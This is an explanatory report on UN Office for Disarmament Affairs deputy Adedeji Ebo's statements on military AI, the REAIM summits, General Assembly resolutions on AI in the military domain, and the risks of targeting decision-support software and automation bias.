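# Adedeji Ebo and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs on military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons

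## Who is Adedeji Ebo, and what has he said about military AI?

Adedeji Ebo is Director and Deputy to the High Representative at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports governments' talks on weapons. The office's newer subjects include "AI in the military domain", the UN's term for all military uses of artificial intelligence, from ordering spare parts to picking targets. Until recently, UN debate about AI and war dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Governments first took up the other uses at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held outside the UN, and then in the General Assembly from December 2024.

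Ebo holds a senior post in this field but has said little about military AI. Most UN statements on the subject come from High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu, Secretary-General António Guterres, or the Office for Disarmament Affairs as a whole.

### The office and Ebo's post

UNODA dates to 1982, when a special session of the General Assembly recommended a department for disarmament. By UNODA's own account, it took its present name in 2007 after several changes. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *United Nations Office of Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)*, the office gives member states substantive and organizational support through the General Assembly and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security.

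In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI. UNODA wrote to all member states on 12 February 2025 to ask for their views and published the replies it received by 11 April. Thirty-one states and the European Union replied in time; the United States was not among them. The resulting non-binding report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarizes the states' views in five sections and gives Guterres's own conclusions in a final one.

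The bulletin that organizes the office (United Nations, 2008) made the High Representative the focal point on disarmament between the Secretariat and member states, and covered the Director and Deputy in a separate section. Ebo stands in when Nakamitsu is away. UNODA's list of statements lists him as "Officer-in-Charge" at the Security Council on 10 March 2026, for a briefing on the resolution about Syria's chemical weapons, and again at the UN Disarmament Commission in April.

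Ebo's background is in military politics rather than technology. He headed the political science department at the Nigerian Defence Academy until 2003, according to the biography in UNIDIR's *Neurotechnologies and their implications for international peace and security* (2025), a conference programme from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. He later became the first chief of the UN's unit on security sector reform, which covers the overhaul of armies, police and the bodies that oversee them. He joined UNODA in March 2020 and ran its Conventional Arms Branch before taking his present post. The latest dated evidence that he holds that post is ECOWAS's *Courtesy Meeting Between H.E Dr. Omar Alieu Touray* (2026), about his visit to the president of the West African bloc's commission in Abuja on 19 August 2026.

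What Ebo says about AI in official speeches is good evidence of UNODA's position but weak evidence of his own, because an official in his position normally states a line that somebody else has set. Ebo (2026), in *Introductory Remarks at the High-Level Panel Event*, spoke on Nakamitsu's behalf and passed on what she "has repeatedly stressed". A month later Ebo (2026), in *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission Informal 2026 Substantive Session*, again spoke for Nakamitsu and phrased requests to governments as options, saying that member states "may also wish to reflect" on the growing role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine. In his one blunt passage, which concerned procedure, he voiced "profound disappointment" that the Commission, a deliberative body open to every UN member, had failed to adopt an agenda.

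### What "AI in the military domain" covers

Neither "AI" nor "military domain" has a settled meaning. UNODA's introductory page, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, says there is no universally agreed definition of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for UNIDIR, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) point out that some armed forces police borders, fight organized crime and deliver medical supplies, while others do little except fight abroad. The same surveillance software can therefore count as military in one country and as policing in another. They sort military work into armed conflict, other operations that need force (such as counter-piracy), support to national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. UNODA's agenda for the UN's three-day meeting on the subject in June 2026 still listed "What is the 'military domain'?" as the first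 question for the session on terminology (*Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

The uses themselves are easier to picture:

- **Intelligence.** Software searches satellite images, drone footage and communications traffic for patterns that human analysts might miss.
- **Logistics.** Software predicts which part of a vehicle will fail and where the spare should be.
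- **Targeting.** A decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends actions to a person who decides, goes through battlefield data and proposes high-value targets. Operators set the limits, such as the area, the time and the tolerance for collateral damage.
- **Cyber operations.** AI watches a network for intruders, or helps to break into someone else's.
- **Nuclear warning.** AI could help to sort the satellite and radar signals that warn of a missile attack. This is the most hypothetical of the five, since secrecy makes any detailed discussion of AI in nuclear command speculative "to a degree", as Persi Paoli and colleagues put it.

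None of these is in itself an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon goes on to attack after its software has produced an output, whereas a decision-support system only makes a recommendation, which a person has to act on. Both may use the same image-recognition model. If the person approves every recommendation without checking, the only difference left is a click, which is one reason why states that wrote to Guterres listed excessive trust in AI among their worries. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI kept the debate on autonomous weapons separate from the one on other military uses of AI, but asked that the two complement each other. Several states would rather discuss them together.

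International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies on both sides of that line. It has three basic rules for attacks:

- **Distinction:** the parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
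- **Precaution:** those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

Persi Paoli and colleagues give examples of how AI could help or hurt compliance with the principles of distinction and proportionality. A program might combine blast radius, population density and time of day to inform a judgement of proportionality, or suggest a tactic that puts fewer civilians at risk. But a vision system trained on data in which most combatants are men may mistake a civilian man for a combatant, failing at the first step of distinction. The General Assembly has affirmed that international law covers the whole life cycle of military AI. In the United Nations report, Guterres called this an important baseline and said that important questions about how the law applies remain open.

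### Ebo's statements, by date

Ebo's earliest traceable remark on AI comes from an undated interview, Exclusive News' *Deficit Has Stalled Disarmament Efforts*, which was online by December 2024. The interview is probably older, since it gives military spending in 2022 as the current figure, and its original publication is unknown. Ebo mentioned AI once, saying that "emerging technologies like AI and drones are complicating conflicts", including in cyberspace and outer space, before moving on to trust between states.

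On 12 May 2025 Ebo took part in the opening of the New York consultations on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists him first among the opening speakers, ahead of the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The listing confirms that he appeared but doesn't show what he said, and the meeting was about autonomous weapons rather than other military uses of AI.

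Ebo came closest to describing his job in an interview with the Nigerian news site TheCable around November 2025, *Between one and three million small arms in circulation in Nigeria*. Claire Mom asked him about UNODA's priorities. He listed nuclear weapons, small arms, ammunition and biological risks, then said that the office helps states with the effects of science and technology on peace and security, "for example, in the area of military applications of artificial intelligence". On West Africa, he named drones and the malicious use of information and communications technology (ICT) but did not mention AI by name. He and the regional bloc had agreed to include both drones and malicious ICT use in an updated cooperation agreement.

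The programme for UNIDIR's annual innovation dialogue on 24 November 2025 listed Ebo on the closing panel, which was about governing neurotechnology (devices that read or influence activity in the brain). It listed other speakers for the panel on neurotechnology's military uses.

Ebo's 2026 speeches add a little more. On 5 March he said only that emerging technologies bring "new risks and complexities into armed conflict", without mentioning AI. The fullest passage is in his April statement to the Disarmament Commission, which is dated 9 April on its title page and 13 April in UNODA's list. He said that technologies including AI and quantum systems "are reshaping conflict faster than governance frameworks can adapt". AI, uncrewed systems and advanced missiles had continued to take root throughout the Commission's three-year cycle, he said, while UN discussion had lagged behind the science.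 He noted that ICT security and outer space had their own forums, but other technologies "still lack a dedicated home". Drawing on a report by the Secretary-General on science and technology, he added that the links between technologies get too little attention. He did not describe a particular military AI system or propose a rule for one.

Three weeks later, Ebo spoke at a youth event held alongside the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Future-Proofing the NPT*, Ebo (2026) included AI among the technologies that are changing the security environment while institutions "are still trying to catch up". He did not mention AI in nuclear command.

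Together, the four texts contain five sentences that mention AI, none of which is about target selection, decision support or nuclear command. Ebo may have said more at the two events in 2025, but his usual subjects are small arms, chemical weapons and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He opened a regional conference on that treaty in Accra in January 2026 (UNODA, 2026).

The office has produced far more. It published *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (UNODA, 2024) six months before the General Assembly's first resolution. With South Korean funding, it ran a series of dialogues for states, researchers and companies, which it summarized in *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*. UNODA's head, Nakamitsu, spoke for the office in New York when a commission set up through the REAIM summits launched its first report. In *Remarks at Launch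 of the First Report of the Global Commission*, Nakamitsu (2025) recalled how new the topic had been to many states only two years before. UNODA also organized the June 2026 meeting in Geneva, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The agenda had Nakamitsu speaking by video at the start and in person on the last day. Ebo was not on the list of speakers. As deputy, he may well have contributed to all this work, but it is the office's work and can't be taken as a statement of his own opinions.

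### Ebo's general argument

Ebo's general view of disarmament is relevant to AI even where he does not apply it. Asked in the Exclusive News interview how work on conventional arms differs from work on nuclear or chemical ones, he said that sorting disarmament by weapon type is "of limited value" because weapons and areas of conflict are interconnected. He gave the example of a cyberattack on a nuclear system. He similarly told Mom that the UN does not rank threats and that the categories are often "interlinked sets of issues".

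The argument from interconnection is a decent reason to look beyond autonomous weapons when considering military AI. An analyst, a targeting cell and a drone can all use the same image-recognition model, and a rule for the drone alone would not cover the other two uses. It is a much weaker reason for a single set of rules. Ebo himself grants that approaches differ, since the aim is to eliminate weapons of mass destruction but to control conventional arms. The success he cites, the 1997 convention against antipersonnel mines, banned one kind of weapon, and its narrow scope probably helped. Software that screens recruits has little in common with software that proposes targets, even when the same military owns both. In its reply to Guterres, Argentina asked for a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses. The argument therefore supports discussing military uses of AI together, though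 that discussion would likely lead to different rules for different uses.

Ebo also holds that disarmament is a political process that depends on will and cooperation. He thinks that states arm when trust falls, and that it is falling now. This is hard to dispute, but it has no bearing on how broad the subject should be, and it is in tension with the complaint that some technologies lack a forum at the UN. Emerging technologies had one in the Disarmament Commission, as item 5 on its provisional agenda for 2026, but the Commission could not adopt the agenda. If political will is lacking, another forum may fail in the same way.

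Finally, Ebo prefers rules that many states make together. He told his interviewer that they are more effective than bilateral ones because they create obligations for a larger group, ideally for everyone. This argument fits military AI better than most subjects, because private companies build much of the technology and it spreads easily, so an agreement between two powers would leave out most future users. States told Guterres that no multilateral framework yet controls the spread of weapons that use AI.

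But an agreement that many states join does not necessarily impose strict obligations. In the April speech, Ebo regretted the expiry of New START, a treaty between only the United States and Russia, and the loss of its agreed caps and mandatory inspections. Few universal agreements have requirements as strict. When only a few states have a capability, as with nuclear command, an agreement among them could matter more than one that every state signs.

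Fairness is another reason Ebo wants everybody included in the discussion. He warned Mom of African "acquiescence to, rather than ownership of" the global disarmament agenda. He was talking about disarmament in general, but the point also applies to AI, because countries that build none of these systems may still have them used against them.

Guterres, not Ebo, made the explicit case for treating military AI as a whole. In the United Nations report, he recommended that states take steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" for the entire subject. Ebo's remark ten months later about technologies without a home suggests a similar view, though he did not say which technologies he meant.

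## What have the REAIM summits and the General Assembly agreed?

Governments have agreed that international law applies to military AI, that people rather than machines are responsible for its use, and that talks should continue. They have not yet gone as far as setting up the dedicated process that Guterres recommended. The agreed points appear in three summit texts and two General Assembly resolutions, none of them binding, and the First Committee approved a third resolution in October 2026. The latest summit text drew fewer endorsements than the earlier two. A majority in the Assembly still supports the resolutions, although the United States has switched from supporting them to joining a small group of opponents.

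### Three summits, three texts

REAIM began as a Dutch and South Korean project. Its summits bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and each has ended with a document that states may endorse.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
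| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 | No | No |

Published counts of the states that endorsed the outcome document at The Hague range from 57 to over 60. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, puts the number at more than 50 for The Hague and more than 60 for Seoul, which favours 57 for The Hague. It also reports that 40 of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit had endorsed its document three weeks after the summit closed. Lower counts of about 35 are probably earlier.

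The first two texts dealt mainly in principles. At The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands, governments agreed a joint call for the responsible development, deployment and use of military AI. The Seoul text went further into what "responsible" should mean and included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. In REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the endorsing states declared that it was time to put the principles into practice. Much of the document is a list of things that a defence ministry could do:

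- train operators and commanders, with a familiarisation phase before a system goes into operational use;
- assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment as systems and threats change;
- tie each system to the defined uses for which somebody has tested it;
- keep audit trails and a way of reporting incidents;
- appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" or equivalent.

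States could share their methods for legal review, visit each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating with each other in a crisis. The endorsing states agreed that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". In their view, how much human involvement is appropriate depends on the context, the function, the system, and the operator's training and fatigue.

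The measures between states are voluntary, and information-sharing is limited to what national security allows. There is no deadline, and nobody checks compliance. A state could endorse the whole document and change nothing, so the burden of the commitments is unlikely to explain why more than half of the participants did not endorse it.

RSIS blames politics and timing. The summit slipped from the second half of 2025 to February 2026 and lost some momentum. Relations between the United States and China had worsened, and Washington and Europe were at odds over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. The commentary rejects the idea that the newer UN track drew states away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both. Their sponsorship is good evidence that those two countries don't see the tracks as rivals, but weaker evidence about other states.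 A small foreign ministry that had voted for an Assembly resolution in December might well have seen little point in endorsing a longer summit text in February.

### What the third summit left out

The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that came out of the summit process, had published its report in September 2025. The states at A Coruña took note of it, but by RSIS's reading, the Pathways include only two of its five core recommendations: to anchor military AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

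The other three did not:

- a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons;
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue;
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

RSIS finds none of the omissions surprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments are wary of the cost of new institutions. The two recommendations that were kept concern what each state does on its own, while the three that were left out would have created a shared treaty, forum and network. The idea of a standing dialogue came up again at the UN eight months later.

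### The first resolution

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the First Committee in the autumn of 2024. The committee approved their draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations press account. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted in favour.

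In the opening and most important statement of the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), member states affirm that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. They name the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law. The life cycle has eleven stages, from pre-design through testing and use to sale and decommissioning. Including the early stages brings early choices into the discussion, so a government that buys a system trained on poor data can't easily argue that the law becomes relevant only when somebody opens fire.

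But "applies to matters governed by it" is nearly a tautology. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution govern attacks, and much less law governs how a ministry designs or buys software. The obvious exception is the legal review of new weapons, which several states stressed to Guterres. Even there, lawyers can dispute whether a program that only gives advice is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. The Assembly did not settle such questions, define its key terms, prohibit any use or open negotiations on a treaty.

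The General Assembly requested a report on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, focused on uses other than autonomous weapons, and a catalogue of the norms that states had already proposed. It also told the Secretary-General to invite views from outside government.

### How to read the Secretary-General's report

The report is 151 pages long, and replies fill all but the first 14. The annexes contain replies from states, the International Committee of the Red Cross, twelve civil society bodies, three research groups and one company, Microsoft. The main text does not summarise the non-state replies, so the Red Cross's legal arguments appear only in the annexes.

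The summary in the Secretary-General's report shows which positions exist, but not how common they are. It uses phrases such as "several States" and "the view was expressed" without names or numbers, and most of the UN's 193 members had not replied in time. Some sentences may reflect only one government's view. For example, a line about distinguishing lethal from non-lethal uses closely follows Argentina's reply.

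The positions on what to do next were far apart. Some states wanted a legally binding framework, and others saw no need for new law at present. Several objected even to the phrase "norms, rules and principles" of responsible use, which they said had no consensus behind it. They were just as divided over where to talk:

- Some preferred the expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Others replied that its mandate is too specific and its membership not universal.
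- Several suggested the Disarmament Commission, and there was also support for the First Committee and, on nuclear questions, the Conference on Disarmament.
- Several wanted a new process, such as an open-ended working group, which any member state could join. Against this stood the view that a new UN process would be inappropriate for now.

In his own conclusions, Guterres said the main challenge was maintaining human responsibility and accountability. He warned that AI can make chemical and biological weapons easier to acquire, and urged states to closely examine civilian AI that could be put to military use. He also suggested that regional organisations develop transparency and confidence-building measures. He argued for a UN role because governments had so far discussed military AI largely elsewhere, and the Assembly had shown that it could run inclusive talks on new technologies and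 hear from companies and scientists. He wanted concrete steps towards a dedicated process at the session that began in September 2025, but did not say what form the process should take or whether it should end in a treaty.

### The second resolution and the American "no"

At that session, the sponsors proposed a smaller step, three days of informal exchanges. On 6 November 2025, the Dutch representative said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated record. The Netherlands therefore proposed to go step by step, with no fixed endpoint. Sixty-three states had co-sponsored the draft by then.

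The committee approved it that day by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, with 167 votes in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining. China, which had not endorsed either of the last two summit texts, was on neither list.

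The American delegation said the resolution risked leading towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) links the new position to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI and to technology companies' claims that even mild international controls would hold them back.

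The American objection is hard to sustain as a description of resolution 80/58, whose main new element was a three-day meeting that could not bind anyone. It is more plausible as a worry about what the process could lead to, because the Dutch had deliberately left the endpoint open and at least one government had told Guterres that voluntary norms could later become the basis of legal commitments. But the Assembly cannot impose a treaty. If other states negotiated one, the United States could decline to join, and staying out of the talks gives it less say over the wording.

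Russia had opposed the subject from the start. Its representative called "responsible use" an exclusively Western approach, built on criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" that are unknown to humanitarian law. He thought the draft exaggerated the risks of AI, which in Russia's view can reduce errors. He also objected to the applicability of human rights law and to the participation of companies and civil society. Iran, which shared some of these objections, found "responsible application" ambiguous and selective and feared that a few countries would monopolise the technology. It also thought it premature to say that existing law fully applies, which puts it at odds with the Assembly's central affirmation.

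### The Geneva meeting

The informal exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted beforehand that, despite their name, they would be the most formal UN process on military AI so far, and that such meetings usually leave no public recording or transcript. The Assembly required only one document, a "written factual summary" that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was to prepare for the First Committee's next session. A factual summary reports what participants said, so the task gave UNODA no mandate to make recommendations.

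UNODA planned thirteen sessions. Three covered a system's life cycle, from the choice of training data to withdrawal from service, and others covered terminology, links to other technologies, and help for states with little expertise. The United States did not attend. Speakers included representatives of Microsoft, a Turkish defence company and an Indian drone maker, as well as researchers from the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

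According to Klare, proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Participants agreed on none of them, and Russia's representative rejected all binding measures. India's ambassador, NDTV reported, argued that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for fair access to the technology for developing countries. Most participants thought more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next.

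### What happened in the autumn of 2026

The first of two developments in October came from the research institute UNIDIR, not from governments or UNODA. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report of 20 October, said that a forum would launch two days later within the centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR had opened that summer. The report calls it the first international forum for key players on the issue, although three REAIM summits had already taken place. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. Related projects include voluntary guidelines for companies and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups.

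Geiss said that the centre had received funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Two of those governments had voted against a three-day meeting of states. Both seem more willing to fund research and discussion than to give other governments a mandate, which would fit the American objection.

The second development was the third resolution, which the First Committee adopted on 30 October with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), on the South Korean government's website. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. This seems to go further than informal exchanges and partly answer the Global Commission's call for a permanent mechanism, though it is a dialogue rather than a negotiation. The resolution also still uses the word "responsible", which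 Russia and Iran had resisted a year earlier.

### Is the UN the right forum?

The best argument for working through the UN is its broad membership. Forty states endorsed the last REAIM summit's text, while 167 voted for General Assembly resolution 80/58. Voting for a resolution is a smaller commitment than endorsing detailed practices, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Some governments complained to Guterres that initiatives outside the UN did not take every state's views into account. The Assembly is also one of the few places where a small country's vote counts the same as a great power's.

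The second argument is that the many existing initiatives should be consolidated. States that wrote to Guterres listed the REAIM texts, an American-led political declaration, a Paris declaration on AI-enabled weapons, work in the G7 and NATO, and several regional efforts. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that the June exchanges could lead to a single forum. It says this is likely to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

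Opponents make the opposite argument about duplication. Russia told the First Committee that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost, and Belarus said the expert group on autonomous weapons could too. This was a fair point in November 2025, but it was much weaker after the Commission failed to adopt an agenda in April 2026. The expert group has the limits that other states had already described to Guterres. Overlap with REAIM is a more serious problem. UNIDIR (2026) reported its director's view that the summits had reached an "inflection point" and that future work needed to fit with the growing UN processes. One sensible division, which the A Coruña text already leans towards, would leave law and common terms to the UN and let REAIM work on testing, training and procurement with the companies that build the systems.

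The best-supported objection is that the process is slow. Russia predicted that the Geneva meeting would repeat well-known positions, as it said had happened at the 2025 New York consultations on autonomous weapons. States did not agree on any measure, which partly supports that prediction. The UN's talks on the security of information and communications technology are a more hopeful precedent. According to UN Transcripts, Belarus praised the unanimous report that ended the latest working group in 2025 and led to a permanent mechanism. Iran drew the opposite lesson from the same talks, saying that after some 25 years states still disagreed about how international law applies.

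Some states told Guterres that any future UN process should be guided by consensus, which would in practice let one determined opponent block it. Majority votes would be quicker, but could produce rules that the United States and Russia had already rejected. Accommodating opponents can also weaken an agreement. The separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened its terms, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Talks on other military uses of AI have not yet produced even a commitment of this kind.

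UNODA does not appear to have backed a particular format. In its agenda for Geneva, it asked delegations for the "pros and cons of the various options" and how to avoid duplicating existing work. The nearest thing to an institutional preference is Guterres's call for a dedicated process. The office has an obvious reason for reserve, since it has to organise whatever the member states decide and serves the five that voted against the Geneva meeting as well as the 167 that voted for it.

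## What does UNODA say about AI that helps choose targets?

UNODA does not appear to have a detailed position of its own on targeting software. Its publications mostly report the views of individual authors, experts and governments, who broadly agree that software may recommend a target but a person must judge whether to attack it. Guterres has said this more firmly than the office has. The main difficulty is ensuring that the person actually exercises judgement, because people can approve a recommendation without being able to assess it.

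### How a recommendation becomes a strike

Academics who wrote to the UN through the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, discuss decision-support systems as part of the "joint targeting cycle", the process armed forces use to find, approve, attack and reassess targets. A simplified version has six steps.

| Step | What happens | Where error can enter | What a reviewer can check |
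|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Drones, satellites, phones and informants supply information | Old images, mistaken identities, gaps | The date and source of each item |
| Pattern finding | Software compares the data with examples of known targets | Examples that don't resemble this war | Test results from similar conditions |
| Recommendation | Software ranks people or places and displays a list | A low threshold, or a score that looks too certain | The reasons for the score and any evidence against it |
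| Human review | Analysts, lawyers and a commander accept or reject each entry | Haste, fatigue, trust in the machine | Independent sources, and whether civilians are present |
| Strike | A crew attacks | People have moved since the approval | A last look at the site |
| Feedback | Analysts record the result, which may train the next version | Recording dead civilians as fighters | Reports from the ground |

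A reviewer usually comes in at the fourth step and sees little of the first three. With many machine-learning systems, even the designers can't fully trace how the software reached a result. UNODA's 2024 paper on military AI discusses a partial remedy called "contestability", features that let users dispute a result. For the reviewer in the table, that would mean seeing the evidence against a target as well as the evidence for it.

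The feedback step can cause gradual harm. If analysts record everyone killed in a strike as a fighter, the next version of the software learns from the previous version's mistakes as though they were successes.

### An invented example

Suppose an army uses software to look for fighters in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. All these figures are invented.

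- It flags 90 fighters and misses 10.
- It also flags 495 of the 9,900 people who are not fighters.
- That makes 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15%, are right.

The manufacturer could truthfully call this software 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. Most of its flags are still wrong, because non-fighters outnumber fighters by 99 to 1 and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. In a group where 30% were fighters, about 89% of the same software's flags would be right. A good test result from a front line is therefore a poor guide to how the software will do in a town.

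A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of the 585 flags needs 195 minutes to check them all. Twenty seconds may be long enough to confirm that a name matches a photograph, but it is hardly long enough to find out who the person is. At ten minutes each, the list takes more than 97 hours. Even a careful reviewer who kept all 90 fighters and caught nine out of ten mistaken flags would still approve about 50 civilians.

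The example shows how much protecting civilians depends on the review. It is not an estimate of how often armies make mistakes, because real systems combine several sources and commanders do not attack everyone a program flags.

### What UNODA has published

The 2024 paper is the most detailed UNODA publication on the subject. It was written by Beyza Unal, who headed UNODA's science and technology unit, and Ulysse Richard, a consultant there, and carries a disclaimer that its views are theirs and not the office's. UNODA's summary of its 2025 discussions, the *Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues*, mostly records what participants thought. The discussions consisted of two webinars, each with about 200 people, and a closed meeting of 33 delegates. The summary is useful as a list of concerns, but it doesn't show how many governments share them.

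Unal and Richard argue that only a person can judge whether an attack is lawful. They would slow decisions in high-risk settings, even where a machine could act faster, to protect civilians from mistakes. Participants in the dialogues similarly held that support tools "should enable, not replace, legality and ethical reasoning". They worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, especially where a display makes the software's output look more certain than it is. They wanted operators to practise deciding when to stop using a system and when to refer a case to somebody senior.

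They also raised the opposite error, in which an operator ignores a correct output because it contradicts what he or she already believes. This matters for civilian protection because detecting families in a building doesn't protect them if the crew dismisses the alert.

Poor data worried both groups. Besides the risk of misidentifying civilians, Unal and Richard warn that peacetime data may not suit a war. They cite a study of commercial face-analysis programs that found an error rate of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Those programs were civilian products doing a different job, so the figures do not apply to targeting, but they do show how a good average can hide a very bad result for one group. Unal and Richard doubt that developers can remove every bias and recommend ruling out those that would cause the most extreme errors.

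Accountability is harder with software because more people contribute to the decision. Unal and Richard explain that responsibility traditionally rests with whoever ordered the attack. With AI, investigators may have to look at developers, operators, commanders and the state, and nobody has settled how to divide responsibility among them. Unal and Richard suggest, among other measures, that governments write legal reviews into their contracts with suppliers. Participants in the dialogues added that responsibility is harder to trace when one model trains another, and asked for better records and clearer roles.

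Both documents describe benefits of the technology. Unal and Richard call it a "humanitarian imperative" to use AI to protect civilians, for example by giving early warning of violence or monitoring a ceasefire. Participants in the dialogues mentioned tools that map where civilians are and help planners reduce incidental harm, but stressed that such benefits are not automatic. UNODA came closest to speaking for itself in the conclusion to its summary, which describes the opportunities as "real but contingent on deliberate safeguards". It considers the risks manageable only with sustained investment in testing, human control and cooperation. This is sensible but too general to help a defence ministry decide whether 20 seconds is enough.

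### What UN officials have said

In an October 2025 speech, Nakamitsu drew attention to a "red line" that the Global Commission on REAIM had proposed, which would ban AI that autonomously selects and engages targets. The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, and she did not discuss software that proposes a target for a person to approve. She also asked diplomats to pay more attention to "responsibility by design", which means building ethics and legal compliance into a system from the start.

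Guterres has gone further. In the United Nations report of June 2025, he accepted that AI could make operations more accurate and reduce human error, benefiting civilians as well as armies. But he wrote that reported uses in current conflicts raise concerns about human control and about AI's role in fighting in densely populated areas. In a message to a conference that March, published by UNIDIR (2025), he said more bluntly that recent conflicts had become "alarming testing grounds" for applications that defy humanitarian law and harm civilians. According to UNRIC (2025), the UN's information centre for Western Europe, he has also said that "human control and judgment must be preserved in every use of force". That wording covers strikes that software recommends as well as those that autonomous weapons carry out.

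No statement by Ebo on target selection could be found. The closest is in his April 2026 speech, where he said that emerging technologies were already "inflicting harm on civilians", without specifying which technologies or how. He may have said more elsewhere. A United Nations record shows that the holder of his post took part in an exchange with the General Assembly's First Committee on 21 October 2025.

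Other bodies' views are easy to mistake for UNODA's. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told reporters in October 2026 that the margin for human judgement was "increasingly narrow". ABC News reported that he found it "quite difficult to say" at which point people lose control. Cordula Droege, chief legal officer of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the Security Council that her organisation bases its views on the results it has seen on battlefields, rather than those that developers claim or hope for.

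Governments disagree about how to describe the human role. Many want human control at all times, and some use the phrase "meaningful human control". Others told Guterres that this concept is too poorly defined, or that it could hamper legitimate research and unduly restrict military AI. The first objection has some merit, since a state could call almost any approval procedure meaningful.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

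The UN documents treat automation bias as a known danger but give little evidence of its size. Experiments suggest that it can be large. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to play the operator of an armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to recall whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

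The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned the volunteers that it could be wrong. But the volunteers reversed their answer in well over half of the cases where the robot's advice contradicted it. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

This is strong evidence that an untrained person who is unsure will defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about a military targeting team. The volunteers were students and members of the public who worked alone from memory, with no second source to consult. A military analyst can look at the image again or ask a colleague, but has probably also seen the software get many cases right. That experience gives the analyst better grounds for trusting the software and makes a rare error harder to spot.

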